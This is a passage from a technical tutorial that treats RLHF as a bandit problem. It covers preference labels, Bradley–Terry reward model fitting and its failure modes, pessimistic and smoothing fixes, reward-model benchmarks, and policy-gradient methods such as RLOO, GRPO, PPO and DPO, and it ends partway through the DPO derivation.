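A fitted Bradley–Terry model cannot supply the weights, because it measures how consistently people prefer a response, not how much better it is. Whitfill and Slocum therefore asked five labelers how much they would hypothetically pay to get the better response instead of the worse one. The labelers gave more than 25,000 judgments and reported that each took 6–10% longer than a plain choice.

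In 401 tests, the labelers also judged whole models, which was feasible because the two models in each test differed on only three prompts. Training on the amounts labelers said they would pay selected the model they preferred 90.3% of the time, compared with 83.3% for training on plain choices. In ordinary fine-tuning, the two methods favored the preferred response about equally often (51.6% and 51.1%). Training on amounts did better when the researchers weighted each case by those amounts, and worse when the responses differed only in style. As intended, it had prioritized major improvements over minor ones. A stated amount is a graded comparison. The labeler still sees both responses together, so their general leniency cancels out, but the amount also records how much the difference matters.

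### When people are still learning what they like

All these formats assume that each person has fixed preferences and reports them with some error. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, drop that assumption. In their problem, a person and an assistant choose arms together. Each round has three steps:

1. The person suggests an arm, based on the rewards so far.
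2. The assistant chooses an arm, which may be a different one.
3. The person sees the reward. The assistant does not, and has only the person's suggestions to learn from.

If the person already knows which arm is best and only makes random slips, the assistant's task is easy. It can choose whichever arm the person has suggested most often. Suppose a user asks for answer A 70% of the time, B 20% and C 10%. Chan and colleagues' bound then limits the total expected regret to

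$$\frac{0.1}{(\sqrt{0.7}-\sqrt{0.2})^2} + \frac{0.4}{(\sqrt{0.7}-\sqrt{0.1})^2} \approx 2.1$$

helpful answers, however long the run. An ordinary bandit learner, which sees the rewards, cannot keep its regret below any fixed limit. The assistant can because the user has already done the learning.

Now suppose the user is still learning which arm is better. A fails the first time and B works, so the user asks for B. The assistant takes this as a preference and keeps supplying B, so the user never gets the evidence that would change the request. Greedy choice locks in the same way, and regret grows linearly. The usual remedy also works here if the user most often suggests the arm with the best average so far. The assistant tries every arm occasionally, at a decreasing rate, and otherwise follows the most common suggestion. Its average regret per round then approaches zero.

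Chan and colleagues simulated people who each used one of five learning rules over 50 rounds with four arms. An assistant that wrongly assumed the person's preferences were fixed left the person worse off under four of the five rules. Under epsilon-greedy, it reduced the total reward by about 4, while an assistant with the correct model of the person raised it by about 2.

The people who were easiest to help were not the best learners. A person who follows Robbins's rule, repeating a choice after a success and switching after a failure, has linear regret when acting alone. But the assistant can infer from each suggestion exactly whether the last arm succeeded, so it can run any bandit method. The pair's regret was 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best unassisted rule. A follow-up, *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (2021), considers people who avoid arms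 with variable rewards, so their choices depend on more than average rewards.

These results come from simulated people, and real users may learn differently. But the problem applies to any rater who judges answers without using them. Someone who reads the two router answers side by side and picks B is predicting which one will work, and might pick A after trying both. Developers could measure how often this happens by asking the same users again after they have tried the answers.

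## Treating a language model's responses as options and fitting a reward model

People can judge each of three router answers many times, but a language model can write far more answers to the same question. To describe the model as a bandit learner, we can treat the prompt as the context and each complete response as one arm. The policy gives every possible response a probability, the model produces one, and the whole response receives a single reward.

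*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced InstructGPT, also calls its training set-up "a bandit environment". The environment presents a random customer prompt, receives a response, returns a reward computed by the reward model, and ends the episode. The next prompt does not depend on the last response.

### Whole responses or single tokens

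A language model writes its response one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, so we can also treat each token as an action. *From r to Q* (2024) formulates this view as a Markov decision process and compares it with the bandit view.

| | Whole-response (bandit) view | Token-by-token view |
|---|---|---|
| **What the learner sees** | The prompt | The prompt and all tokens so far |
| **Action** | A complete response | The next token |
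| **What follows** | The episode ends | The same text with one more token |
| **Reward** | One score | Zero until the last token, then one score |

Adding a token always has the same result, so a series of token choices produces exactly one response. If $x$ is the prompt and $y$ is a response with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_H$, its probability is

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{H} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

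Every policy has the same expected reward in both views. They differ only in how the learner uses the reward to improve.

*Back to Basics* (2024) argues that there is no need to model unfinished responses, because the reward model gives a score only at the final token. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a setup in which an automatic checker supplies the reward. It argues that the problem, though formally described as a Markov decision process, reduces to a contextual bandit.

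The case for the token view is that a single score gives little information about a long text. Suppose a 100-token answer gets a low score only because its last sentence tells the user to reset the wrong device. A learner that treats the answer as one action makes all 100 tokens less likely, including the 80 that were fine. To learn that only the ending was bad, it needs other answers with the same beginning and a better ending. *DPO Meets PPO* (2024) therefore assigns rewards to individual tokens, and argues that a rule mapping prompts to whole sentences does not capture how a language model writes.

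People still give only one judgment per response, so the learner has to infer any rewards for parts of it. Kaufmann and colleagues explain that researchers in games and robotics usually assume an episode's reward is the sum of the rewards for its steps. Steps that often occur in preferred episodes then get high rewards. For language models, they describe a 2024 method by Chan and colleagues (not the group that studied the assistive bandit). This method divides the reward model's score among the tokens according to the model's attention weights, which indicate how strongly each token influenced the score.

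Systems often mix the two views. InstructGPT's bandit environment also subtracts a small penalty at each token to keep the policy near the reference policy. Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that nearly all RLHF programs set the discount factor to 1, even when they treat tokens as actions. With a factor of 0.99, a 300-token answer with a score of 1 would be worth 0.05 at its first token, while a 20-token answer with a score of 0.1 would be worth 0.08, so training would favor the short answer despite its lower score.

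The bandit view is accurate when people judge a single reply as a whole, and it allows simpler training methods. The token view is worth the extra trouble when there is feedback on parts of a response, such as a check on each step of a calculation.

### Conversations and agents

The bandit view is wrong when a reply changes what happens next. Answer A had the higher immediate reward, but B was the better first reply when it ended by asking which router the user had. A learner that scores each reply separately would choose A. The developers could score the whole conversation instead, but the outcome would then include the user's messages, which the model does not choose.

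The same problem arises when a model acts as an agent. Suppose it can log in to the router and run commands. A restart may succeed or fail, and the right second command depends on which happened, so each arm would have to be a complete plan with a command for every possible result. With ten commands, two possible results each time and five steps, there are $10^{31}$ such plans, compared with $10^5$ fixed lists of commands. A Markov decision process avoids this by letting the policy choose again at each step.

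People can still compare whole episodes in this setting. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) extends its bandit analysis to such cases by replacing the reward of one response with the total reward of an episode. If the episode has only one step, the problem is again a contextual bandit.

### More arms than anyone can try

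With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 100 positions, the number of possible responses to one prompt is

$$50{,}000^{100} \approx 10^{470}.$$

UCB1 begins by choosing every arm once, which is impossible with this many responses. Most of them are nonsense that a trained model would almost never produce, but even if only two tokens were reasonable at each position, there would still be about $10^{30}$ responses. InstructGPT's developers collected rankings of four to nine responses for about 33,000 prompts. If each prompt had one ranking, people read at most about 300,000 responses.

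With a fixed set of arms, the learner finds out about each arm by trying it repeatedly. A language model seldom produces the same long response twice, so the learner has to use people's judgments of one response to estimate the value of others. The main change from the k-armed problem is therefore that the learner fits a reward model instead of keeping an average for each arm. The reward model is a function $r_\theta(x,y)$ that computes a score from the text of the prompt $x$ and the response $y$.

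Zhu and colleagues analyze a simple version in which the score is a weighted sum of $d$ features of the text,

$$r_\theta(x,y) = \theta^\top \phi(x,y).$$

In a language model, the features $\phi$ can be the numbers the network computes just before its final layer. Suppose one feature measures the number of steps in an answer, and a person prefers an answer with four steps to one with nine. Fitting the reward model to this preference lowers the weight on that feature, which also lowers the scores of all other answers with many steps, including those nobody has read. If the preferred answer was also more polite, the fit raises the weight on any feature that measures politeness, even if the person didn't care about politeness.

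Zhu and colleagues prove that the error in weights fitted to $n$ comparisons is at most of order $\sqrt{d/n}$ with high probability. The number of possible responses does not appear in this bound, but the bound measures error only in the directions that the comparisons cover. If no pair differs in a feature, the data contain no information about its weight.

### The loss and its gradient

Ouyang and colleagues built their reward model from a language model they had already trained on good human-written answers. They removed its final layer, which produces token probabilities, and trained the network to output a single number. The language model they wanted to improve had up to 175 billion parameters, but the reward model had only 6 billion, because a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable in training and took much more computing power.

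The training data are pairs of a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ to the same prompt. Write $r_w$ and $r_l$ for their scores. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the predicted probability of the person's choice is $p = \sigma(r_w - r_l)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. The loss for the pair and its gradient are

$$\ell = -\ln p, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial r_w} = -(1-p), \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial r_l} = 1-p.$$

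Training moves against the gradient, so it raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's by amounts proportional to $1-p$. These changes are large when the loser currently has the higher score and small when the winner's score is already much higher.

| Winner's lead in score | Predicted probability $p$ | Loss | Size of push |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.12 | 2.13 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
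| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.12 |

If people prefer A to B in 60 comparisons out of 100, the pushes balance when $60(1-p) = 40p$, where $p$ is now the predicted probability that A wins. This gives $p = 0.6$ and a lead of 0.41 for A.

In the simple version with features, the weights move in the direction $\phi(x,y_w) - \phi(x,y_l)$. Any feature with the same value in both responses cancels out, so comparing two equally long responses doesn't directly change the weight for length.

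Comparisons determine the scores only up to an added constant, so Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores to make the answers written by their labelers average 0. A positive score then means that a response scored higher than the labelers' answers did on average.

### Ranking several responses at once

Ouyang and colleagues asked each labeler to rank four to nine responses to a prompt. A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, because each response can be paired with K−1 others and multiplying K by K−1 counts every pair twice.

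When the researchers shuffled all pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, since each response contributed to as many as K−1 separate updates. They therefore processed all the pairs from a prompt together, with the loss

$$-\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}} \sum_{(w,l)} \ln \sigma(r_w - r_l).$$

The division gives a ranking of nine responses the same total weight as a ranking of four. This method also takes less computation, because the network scores each response once and reuses that score in every pair. Nine responses require nine computations for 36 pairs.

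Splitting a ranking into pairs treats the pairs as if people had judged them separately. With the Bradley–Terry rewards used earlier for the router answers, three separate comparisons of A, B and C would form a cycle 20% of the time, but a ranking cannot contain a cycle. The Plackett–Luce model instead treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which the person picks the best of all K responses, then the best of those left, and so on, each time with probability proportional to $e^{r}$. Under this model, the order A, B, C has probability 3/6 × 2/3 = 1/3, whereas multiplying the three pairwise probabilities gives 0.30.

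Zhu and colleagues proved that both methods recover the true weights as the data grow, if people follow the Plackett–Luce model. The full ranking method is more efficient with large samples, but splitting the rankings is a sound approximation. They also cite advice that people should not have to rank more than about seven options. InstructGPT's labelers sometimes had to rank more.

### One lucky win

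Suppose people have compared A with B 1,000 times but A with C only once, and C, the worst of the three answers, had a 25% chance of winning that comparison. If C won, the loss for the pair always falls as C's lead over A grows, from 0.31 at a lead of 1 to 0.007 at 5 and 0.00005 at 10. A fit with a separate score for each answer therefore raises C's score without limit, and a policy trained on these scores would choose C.

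Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, use almost the same example to explain why reward models get worse with too much training. They prove that collecting more data may not help. For every dataset size above 500, there is a three-armed problem in which the fitted model selects an arm with reward 0 instead of one with reward 1 with probability at least 9%. In this problem, one of the poor arms appears in about one comparison per dataset. It has about a 37% chance of appearing exactly once, and a 27% chance of then winning that comparison. With many such arms, it is almost certain that at least one will win by luck.

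Nearly every response in RLHF is in C's position. People see each response in only one ranking, and the top response in that ranking has won all its comparisons. If each response had a separate score, every top-ranked response would get an unbounded one. In practice, this doesn't happen because responses share the network's parameters and developers stop training early.

Ouyang and colleagues trained their reward model for one pass over the data. The 2024 paper explains why early stopping works in the bandit case. If all scores start equal, one gradient step makes each arm's score proportional to its wins minus its losses. Suppose A beat B in 600 of 1,000 comparisons and lost its one comparison with C. The differences are +199 for A, +1 for C and −200 for B, so A comes first. But this rule also rewards arms for appearing often. An arm that wins 550 of 1,000 comparisons gets +100, while one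 that wins 45 of 50 gets +40.

### When the top score goes to the less preferred answer

Collecting enough comparisons of every pair corrects the error caused by a lucky win, but it does not help when people's preferences do not fit the Bradley–Terry model. In the earlier case, A beats both B and C 55% of the time and B beats C 95% of the time. If people compare each pair 100 times, A wins 110 comparisons, B wins 140 and C wins 50.

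The fit stops adjusting the scores only when each arm's predicted wins equal its actual wins, so it ranks the Borda winner first when every pair is compared equally often. Here the fitted scores are 1.33 for B, 0.89 for A and 0 for C.

| Pair | People's choices | Fitted model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 55% | 39% |
| A over C | 55% | 71% |
| B over C | 95% | 79% |

The fitted reward model scores B above A, although most users prefer A and the data record this correctly. A policy trained to maximize the score would give users B.

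The result also depends on which pairs people compared. If comparisons of A with B greatly outnumber the others, the fit has to match that pair, and A gets the highest score. The highest-scoring answer would then change even though nobody's opinion had changed. Developers can detect the problem by comparing the predicted and observed winning rates for each pair, which requires several judgments per pair.

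### Pessimism about rarely compared responses

UCB1 can safely add a bonus to the estimated reward of seldom-tried arms because the next reward corrects an estimate that is too high. A policy trained on a fixed reward model gets no such correction, so Zhu and colleagues (2023) recommend subtracting a penalty for uncertainty from the estimated reward instead.

Their method, pessimistic maximum likelihood, works as follows:

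1. Fit the weights $\hat\theta$ to the comparisons in the ordinary way.
2. Form the set $\Theta$ of all weights that lie close enough to $\hat\theta$ to be plausible. The set is narrow in directions that the comparisons cover well and wide in the others.
3. For each policy $\pi$, compute the lowest value that any plausible weights give it,

$$\hat J(\pi) = \min_{\theta \in \Theta} \mathbb{E}_x\left[\theta^\top\bigl(\phi(x,\pi(x)) - v\bigr)\right],$$

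   where $v$ contains the features of a reference response.

4. Choose the policy for which this lowest value is highest.

In the router example with 1,000 comparisons of A with B and one of A with C, let A be the reference, with a score of 0. The penalty for each other answer is then $c/\sqrt{m}$, where $m$ is the number of its comparisons with A and $c$ is a constant. If $c$ = 3 and the developers limit any lead in score to 2, the penalty lowers C's score from 2 to −1 and B's only from −0.41 to −0.50, so A comes first. If C had instead won 75 of 100 comparisons with A, a penalty of 0.30 would lower its score from 1.10 to 0.80, and the method would choose C.

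Subtracting a reference matters because comparisons only measure differences between responses. Without the subtraction, the method could heavily penalize a response for features that all responses share, even though those features don't affect the choice.

Zhu and colleagues constructed a problem with four actions in which a policy based on the ordinary fit has an expected loss of at least 0.1 for every number of comparisons $n$ above one. In the same problem, the pessimistic policy's loss falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. This guarantee requires the data to cover the best response well, but not every response. If people never compared an excellent response with anything, the pessimistic policy will not choose it. The guarantee also assumes that the scores are a weighted sum of known features, which is only roughly true of real reward models.

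The exact method is impractical for a large neural network because finding all plausible weights is too hard. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the penalty for diverging from the reference policy has a similar effect, since it keeps the policy near responses that the data cover.

### Replacing labels with predictions

The 2024 paper proposes a repair that works with any network. It changes the labels during training. Each comparison starts with a label $y$ of 1 if the first response won and 0 if it lost. After each update of the reward model, the label becomes

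$$y_{\text{new}} = (1-\beta)\,y + \beta\,p,$$

where $p$ is the model's current prediction that the first response wins. Here β is a smoothing rate, not the strength of the KL penalty.

C's only win over A is a single comparison, which hardly moves the scores, so the prediction stays near 0.5. With $\beta$ = 0.7, the label goes from 1 to 0.65, then to about 0.55 and 0.51. By the time the model could fit this comparison closely, the label barely favors C. The 1,000 comparisons of A with B move the scores much faster, so the model learns that difference before the labels fade.

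This depends on the step sizes, which have to let the model learn common pairs quickly while their labels change slowly. *Iterative Data Smoothing* shows that the simplified process has only one fixed point, where all scores are equal and all labels are one half, so training forever would erase the learned preferences.

In simulations with 60 comparisons of 10 or 20 arms, data smoothing produced the best policy, while the ordinary fit and the pessimistic method both overfitted. The pessimistic method probably failed because subtracting a finite penalty does not help when the scores are unbounded. The simulations used only one random seed, so they are weak evidence about how often each method succeeds.

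They also tested smoothing on reward models with 125 million to 3 billion parameters. A separate model with 6 billion parameters supplied the labels in place of a person, so they could measure the true reward. The ordinary fit began to overfit after one or two passes through the data, but with smoothing the loss on new comparisons kept falling. Policies trained on the smoothed reward model also kept improving for longer. Since the labels followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly, the experiment does not test what happens when people's preferences violate it.

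### Turning comparisons into rewards on demand

A more general question is whether learning from comparisons needs new reinforcement learning methods at all. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, show that it often does not. They place a program between an ordinary learner and the people. The learner asks for rewards as usual, and the program answers in these steps:

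1. Keep a set of all reward functions that fit the comparisons so far, and one fixed reference response.
2. When the learner asks for a response's reward, check whether all the functions in the set roughly agree on how much better it is than the reference.
3. If they agree, return that value without asking anyone.
4. If they disagree, have people compare the response with the reference many times. Convert the share of wins into a reward, and remove the functions that no longer fit.

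If C is the reference answer and a new answer beats it in 75 of 100 comparisons, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the new answer a reward of ln 3 ≈ 1.10. The learner uses this number like any other reward.

Wang and colleagues proved that learning from human comparisons takes no more trials than learning from direct rewards, as long as the learner tolerates small errors in the rewards. The number of comparisons needed depends on how complicated the reward function is, not on how long the learner trains. Standard RLHF also separates human judgment from training, but it fits the whole reward model first. That works only if the initial comparisons cover the responses that matter, and finding those responses requires exploration.

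The bound on the number of human comparisons grows with $1/\alpha^2$, where $\alpha$ is the smallest slope of the curve that turns reward differences into winning probabilities. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the slope is 0.20 at a difference of 1 but only 0.0066 at a difference of 5. Allowing differences up to 5 instead of 1 multiplies $1/\alpha^2$ by nearly 900. When one response almost always wins, it takes many comparisons to tell how much better it is.

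If people were perfectly consistent, it would sometimes be impossible to learn the best choice from their preferences. Suppose everyone always prefers A to B and B to C. A learner that can pick any answer should pick A. But if it must choose between getting B for certain and an even chance of A or C, the better choice depends on how much the rewards differ, not just on their order. The Bradley–Terry model infers those differences from how often people disagree, and here they never do. The same difficulty arises if nobody knows the curve that relates rewards to choices.

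When no reward function fits the preferences, Wang and colleagues aim for the von Neumann winner. They extend the idea behind Sparring, in which two learners compete against each other, to problems with changing states. In the simplest version, people judge only the final state of each episode, and existing methods for arbitrarily changing rewards are enough.

### Reward models in 2025 and 2026

*Reward Auditor* (2025) divides current reward models into three families. Models in the first family, like InstructGPT's reward model, are language models with an added layer that outputs one score. Generative reward models use a language model as a judge and may use the probability it assigns to a verdict as the score. In the third family, developers train the policy directly on preferences and calculate an implied reward from its probabilities. For open-ended tasks, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement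 Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) also lists rubric-based rewards, where a judge checks a response against written criteria.

Developers no longer have to collect their own comparisons. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training a language model, scores responses with an existing 8-billion-parameter reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, and subtracts a penalty that grows with the length of the response. It takes only the prompts from an older preference dataset, and no person judges the responses during training.

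The usual test of a reward model is its accuracy on comparisons left out of its training data. InstructGPT's reward models predicted the choices of labelers who had supplied training data 72.4% of the time, and those of other labelers 69.6%. The training labelers agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time, so there was little room for improvement. If 60% of people prefer A to B, no reward model can predict which one each person will choose with more than 60% accuracy.

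RewardBench, the most widely used public test, avoids much of this disagreement by using pairs in which one response is meant to be clearly better. According to *Reason Only When Needed* (2026), it covers chat, reasoning and safety, and a later test, RM-Bench, checks whether reward models' scores reflect small differences in content and are not inflated by attractive style.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made the test harder. For most of its 1,865 prompts, the reward model has to pick the one good response out of four, so random guessing scores 25% instead of 50%. One group of prompts has several correct answers each, such as a request to name a color of the rainbow. On these, a reward model should score every correct answer above every wrong one without strongly preferring one correct answer to another. The best model in the paper's comparison scored 84.1 overall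 but 66.3 on following precise instructions. The reward model that Rufus-Air uses scored 78.4 overall and 50.0 on precise instructions.

Malik and colleagues then tested whether these scores predict how useful a reward model is. In one experiment, a language model wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and each of 113 reward models picked the response it scored highest. Benchmark scores correlated strongly with the quality of the chosen responses (0.87). The experiment's task is similar to the benchmark's, since in both the reward model chooses from a small fixed set of arms.

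Benchmark scores were much less predictive of training results. Malik and colleagues trained the same language model with 17 different reward models. Before training, the language model averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Suitable reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all raised that average to about 60. Some reward models with higher benchmark scores hardly helped, because they came from a different line of models than the language model did. Even two models with the same original ancestor could be a poor match if their later training differed. Results also fell when the reward model had been trained on a different kind of prompt. Malik and colleagues advise developers to use the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to train one from their own language model, instead of using the finished reward model.

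Newer tests address other gaps. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes a test that varies how long a response is and where an error appears in it. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) tests reward models on long research reports. Having experts judge enough of these reports for training would be too expensive.

*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) addresses preferences that differ between users, which general quality tests don't measure. In bandit terms, the missing part of the context is information about the user, as it was for the support system that could not tell beginners from network engineers.

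## Training the language model on the learned reward

Once developers have a reward model, training the language model is again a bandit problem with numerical rewards, as it was when users marked the router answers 0 or 1. In some ways it is easier. Scores require only computing time, so developers can collect millions of them, and a poor response does no harm because no user sees it. The scores also aren't noisy, since a reward model like InstructGPT's always gives the same response the same score.

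The reward model also repeats its mistakes, so its new scores cannot correct an earlier error the way new feedback from users can. The learner has plenty of rewards, but its results depend on their accuracy.

### The gradient bandit algorithm

UCB1 and Thompson sampling keep a record for each arm, which is impossible with $10^{470}$ possible responses. The gradient bandit algorithm changes the choice probabilities directly, and this idea carries over to a language model. In the k-armed version, each arm has a number $H_i$, and the learner chooses arm $i$ with probability

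$$\pi_i = \frac{e^{H_i}}{\sum_j e^{H_j}}.$$

Only the differences between these numbers matter. Albrecht and Herrmann (2024), in *Multi-Armed Bandits*, a set of lecture slides, derive the update from the policy's expected reward, $J = \sum_j \pi_j\mu_j$. Write $[i=j]$ for 1 if $i$ and $j$ are the same arm and 0 otherwise. Raising $H_i$ changes the probability of arm $j$ at the rate $\pi_j([i=j] - \pi_i)$, so

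$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial H_i} = \sum_j \mu_j\,\pi_j\bigl([i=j] - \pi_i\bigr) = \pi_i\,(\mu_i - J).$$

An arm's number should therefore rise if its mean reward is above the policy's current average. If the system shows each router answer a third of the time, $J$ is 0.533 and the three slopes are +0.056 for A, +0.022 for B and −0.078 for C.

The learner does not know the means, so it uses the reward it has just seen. After arm $a$ returns reward $r$, it updates every arm's number:

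$$H_i \leftarrow H_i + \alpha\,(r - b)\bigl([a=i] - \pi_i\bigr).$$

Here $\alpha$ is a step size and $b$ is the reward baseline, usually the average of past rewards. On average, this update follows the slope of $J$ for any $b$ that does not depend on the chosen arm, because $b$ multiplies a term whose average is $\pi_i - \pi_i = 0$.

The baseline reduces noise. Suppose the marks were 4 and 5 instead of 0 and 1. A user whom C fails to help returns a 4, and without a baseline the update makes C more likely. The same happens to A and B when the system shows them, so the increases cancel out in the long run, but early on the policy favors whichever answer it happened to try first. With a baseline of 4.53, the failure makes C less likely, exactly as a 0 does with a baseline of 0.53. On a version of the ten-armed testbed with mean rewards around 4, the algorithm chose the best arm much less often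 without a baseline.

The algorithm can also get stuck on one arm. If the policy gives that arm a probability of 1, the term $[a=i] - \pi_i$ is zero for every arm, and no reward can change the policy.

### From one arm to a group of responses

A language model has no separate number for each response. All its responses depend on the same parameters $\theta$. REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, updates these parameters by

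$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,(r - b)\,\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

If the parameters are the numbers $H_i$, the derivative of $\ln \pi_a$ with respect to $H_i$ is $[a=i] - \pi_i$, so the gradient bandit algorithm is a special case. The difference $r - b$ is the advantage of the response. The logarithm of a response's probability is a sum over its tokens, so a positive advantage raises the probability of every token in the response, and a negative advantage lowers it.

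Prompts differ in difficulty, so a single average reward makes a poor baseline. If responses to router questions score around 0.8 and poems around 0.2, a baseline of 0.5 reinforces nearly every router answer, good or bad. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) instead samples K responses to the same prompt and compares each with the average of the others:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq i} r_j = \frac{K}{K-1}\,(r_i - \bar r),$$

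where $\bar r$ is the average of all K scores. Leaving out a response's own score keeps its baseline independent of that response. As the second form shows, including it would only make every advantage smaller by the same factor.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced, subtracts the whole group's average score from each response's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. For four responses with scores of 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, the standard deviation is 0.255 and the two methods give these advantages.

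| Score | Average of the other three | RLOO advantage | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.367 | 0.533 | 1.57 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.533 | −0.133 | −0.39 |
| 0.2 | 0.600 | −0.400 | −1.18 |

The second response has no effect on the policy in either method, because its score equals the average of the others. If the scores were 0.520, 0.500, 0.495 and 0.485, the RLOO advantages would be twenty times smaller, but the GRPO advantages would stay the same because of the division. Differences that small may be just error in the reward model, but GRPO trains on them as strongly as on large ones.

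GRPO takes another component from proximal policy optimization (PPO), the method behind InstructGPT. Generating responses is slow, so developers often take several training steps on one batch. After the first step, the responses come from a slightly outdated policy, so PPO multiplies each token's advantage by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. It stops raising a token's probability once this ratio passes a limit such as 1.2, and stops lowering it once the ratio falls below a limit such as 0.8. PPO also trains a second network to predict the final reward from each unfinished response, and uses the predictions as its reward baseline. GRPO keeps the limits but replaces the second network with the group average, which saves a lot of memory.

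### Simple methods against PPO, and practice in 2026

In *Back to Basics* (2024), Ahmadian and colleagues asked whether RLHF needed PPO's extra components. They trained models with about 7 billion parameters to summarize posts and to hold helpful, harmless conversations. They then used GPT-4 to compare the models' responses with the summaries or preferred replies in the datasets. The table shows the percentage of comparisons each method won.

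| Method | Summaries (Pythia) | Dialogue (Pythia) | Dialogue (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four responses | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| RLOO, two responses | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| REINFORCE, average baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| Direct preference optimization | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

Ahmadian and colleagues attribute the result to the policy's starting point. PPO's limits protect a policy from destructive updates, which are common when a learner starts from random behavior. A trained language model already concentrates its probability on a few sensible tokens, and its policy changes slowly. The limits took effect less than 5% of the time, and removing them did no harm.

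RLOO also beat a method that trains only on the best response in each group, with an average win rate of 61.9% against 59.5% for groups of four. Poor responses evidently contain useful information too. Adding noise to the scores hurt the best-response method much more than RLOO, since a single wrong score can change which response it trains on.

The results may overstate PPO's deficit. In the dialogue task with Llama, PPO's responses averaged only 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for RLOO, so that run may have gone badly. The study also used a language model as the judge and did not test what happens when training exploits errors in the reward model.

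Later practice has mostly moved toward comparing responses within a group. In the November 2026 edition of his book, Lambert describes several successors to GRPO, two of which address problems in very large models.

- **Group sequence policy optimization (GSPO)** uses one ratio per response. If each token in a 1,000-token response becomes 1% more likely, the whole response becomes about 21,000 times more likely, so GSPO takes the geometric mean over the tokens, which is 1.01.
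- **Clipped importance sampling policy optimization (CISPO)** limits the weight of a token instead of dropping the token from the update. Under PPO's rule, a rare token that starts an important step of reasoning can quickly reach the limit and then get no further push.

Dr. GRPO, another variant, removes the division by the standard deviation. Its advantages are then the same as RLOO's, apart from the factor $K/(K-1)$.

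### The penalty for leaving the reference policy

Training that only maximizes the score would put all the probability on one response, the one with the highest score. To prevent this, RLHF usually maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

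where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy. The policy with the highest value has an exact formula:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give a short proof. Substituting the formula into the objective turns it into

$$\beta\ln Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

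The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second is zero only if $\pi = \pi^*$.

Suppose the reference policy assigns probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 to the router answers A, B and C, and the reward model correctly scores those answers at 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3.

| | A | B | C | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| β = 0.2 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
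| β = 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.01 | about 0 | 0.70 |

With the stronger penalty, the policy still shows B almost as often as A. In an ordinary bandit problem, this would permanently lose reward, since A is known to be better. Practitioners accept this loss in RLHF because the penalty limits the harm from wrong scores, and because users often want varied answers.

Developers cannot compute $Z(x)$ for a real language model, which would require summing over all possible responses. REINFORCE and RLOO approach the solution by subtracting the penalty from each sampled response's score, which becomes

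$$r(x,y) - \beta\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

At β = 0.2, A's penalty in the optimal policy is 0.16, B's is 0.06, and C gets a bonus of 0.24 because it has become rarer. All three adjusted scores are then 0.54, so every advantage is zero and training no longer changes the policy.

### Direct preference optimization

The formula for the optimal policy also works in reverse. Taking logarithms gives the reward in terms of the policy:

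$$r(x,y) = \beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\ln Z(x).$$

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so $\beta\ln Z(x)$ cancels. For the model in training, write the remaining term as $u(y) = \beta\,[\ln\pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \ln\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)]$. Rafailov and colleagues put $u$ in place of the reward in the usual reward-model loss for a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$:

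$$-\ln\sigma\bigl(u(y_w) - u(y_l)\bigr).$$

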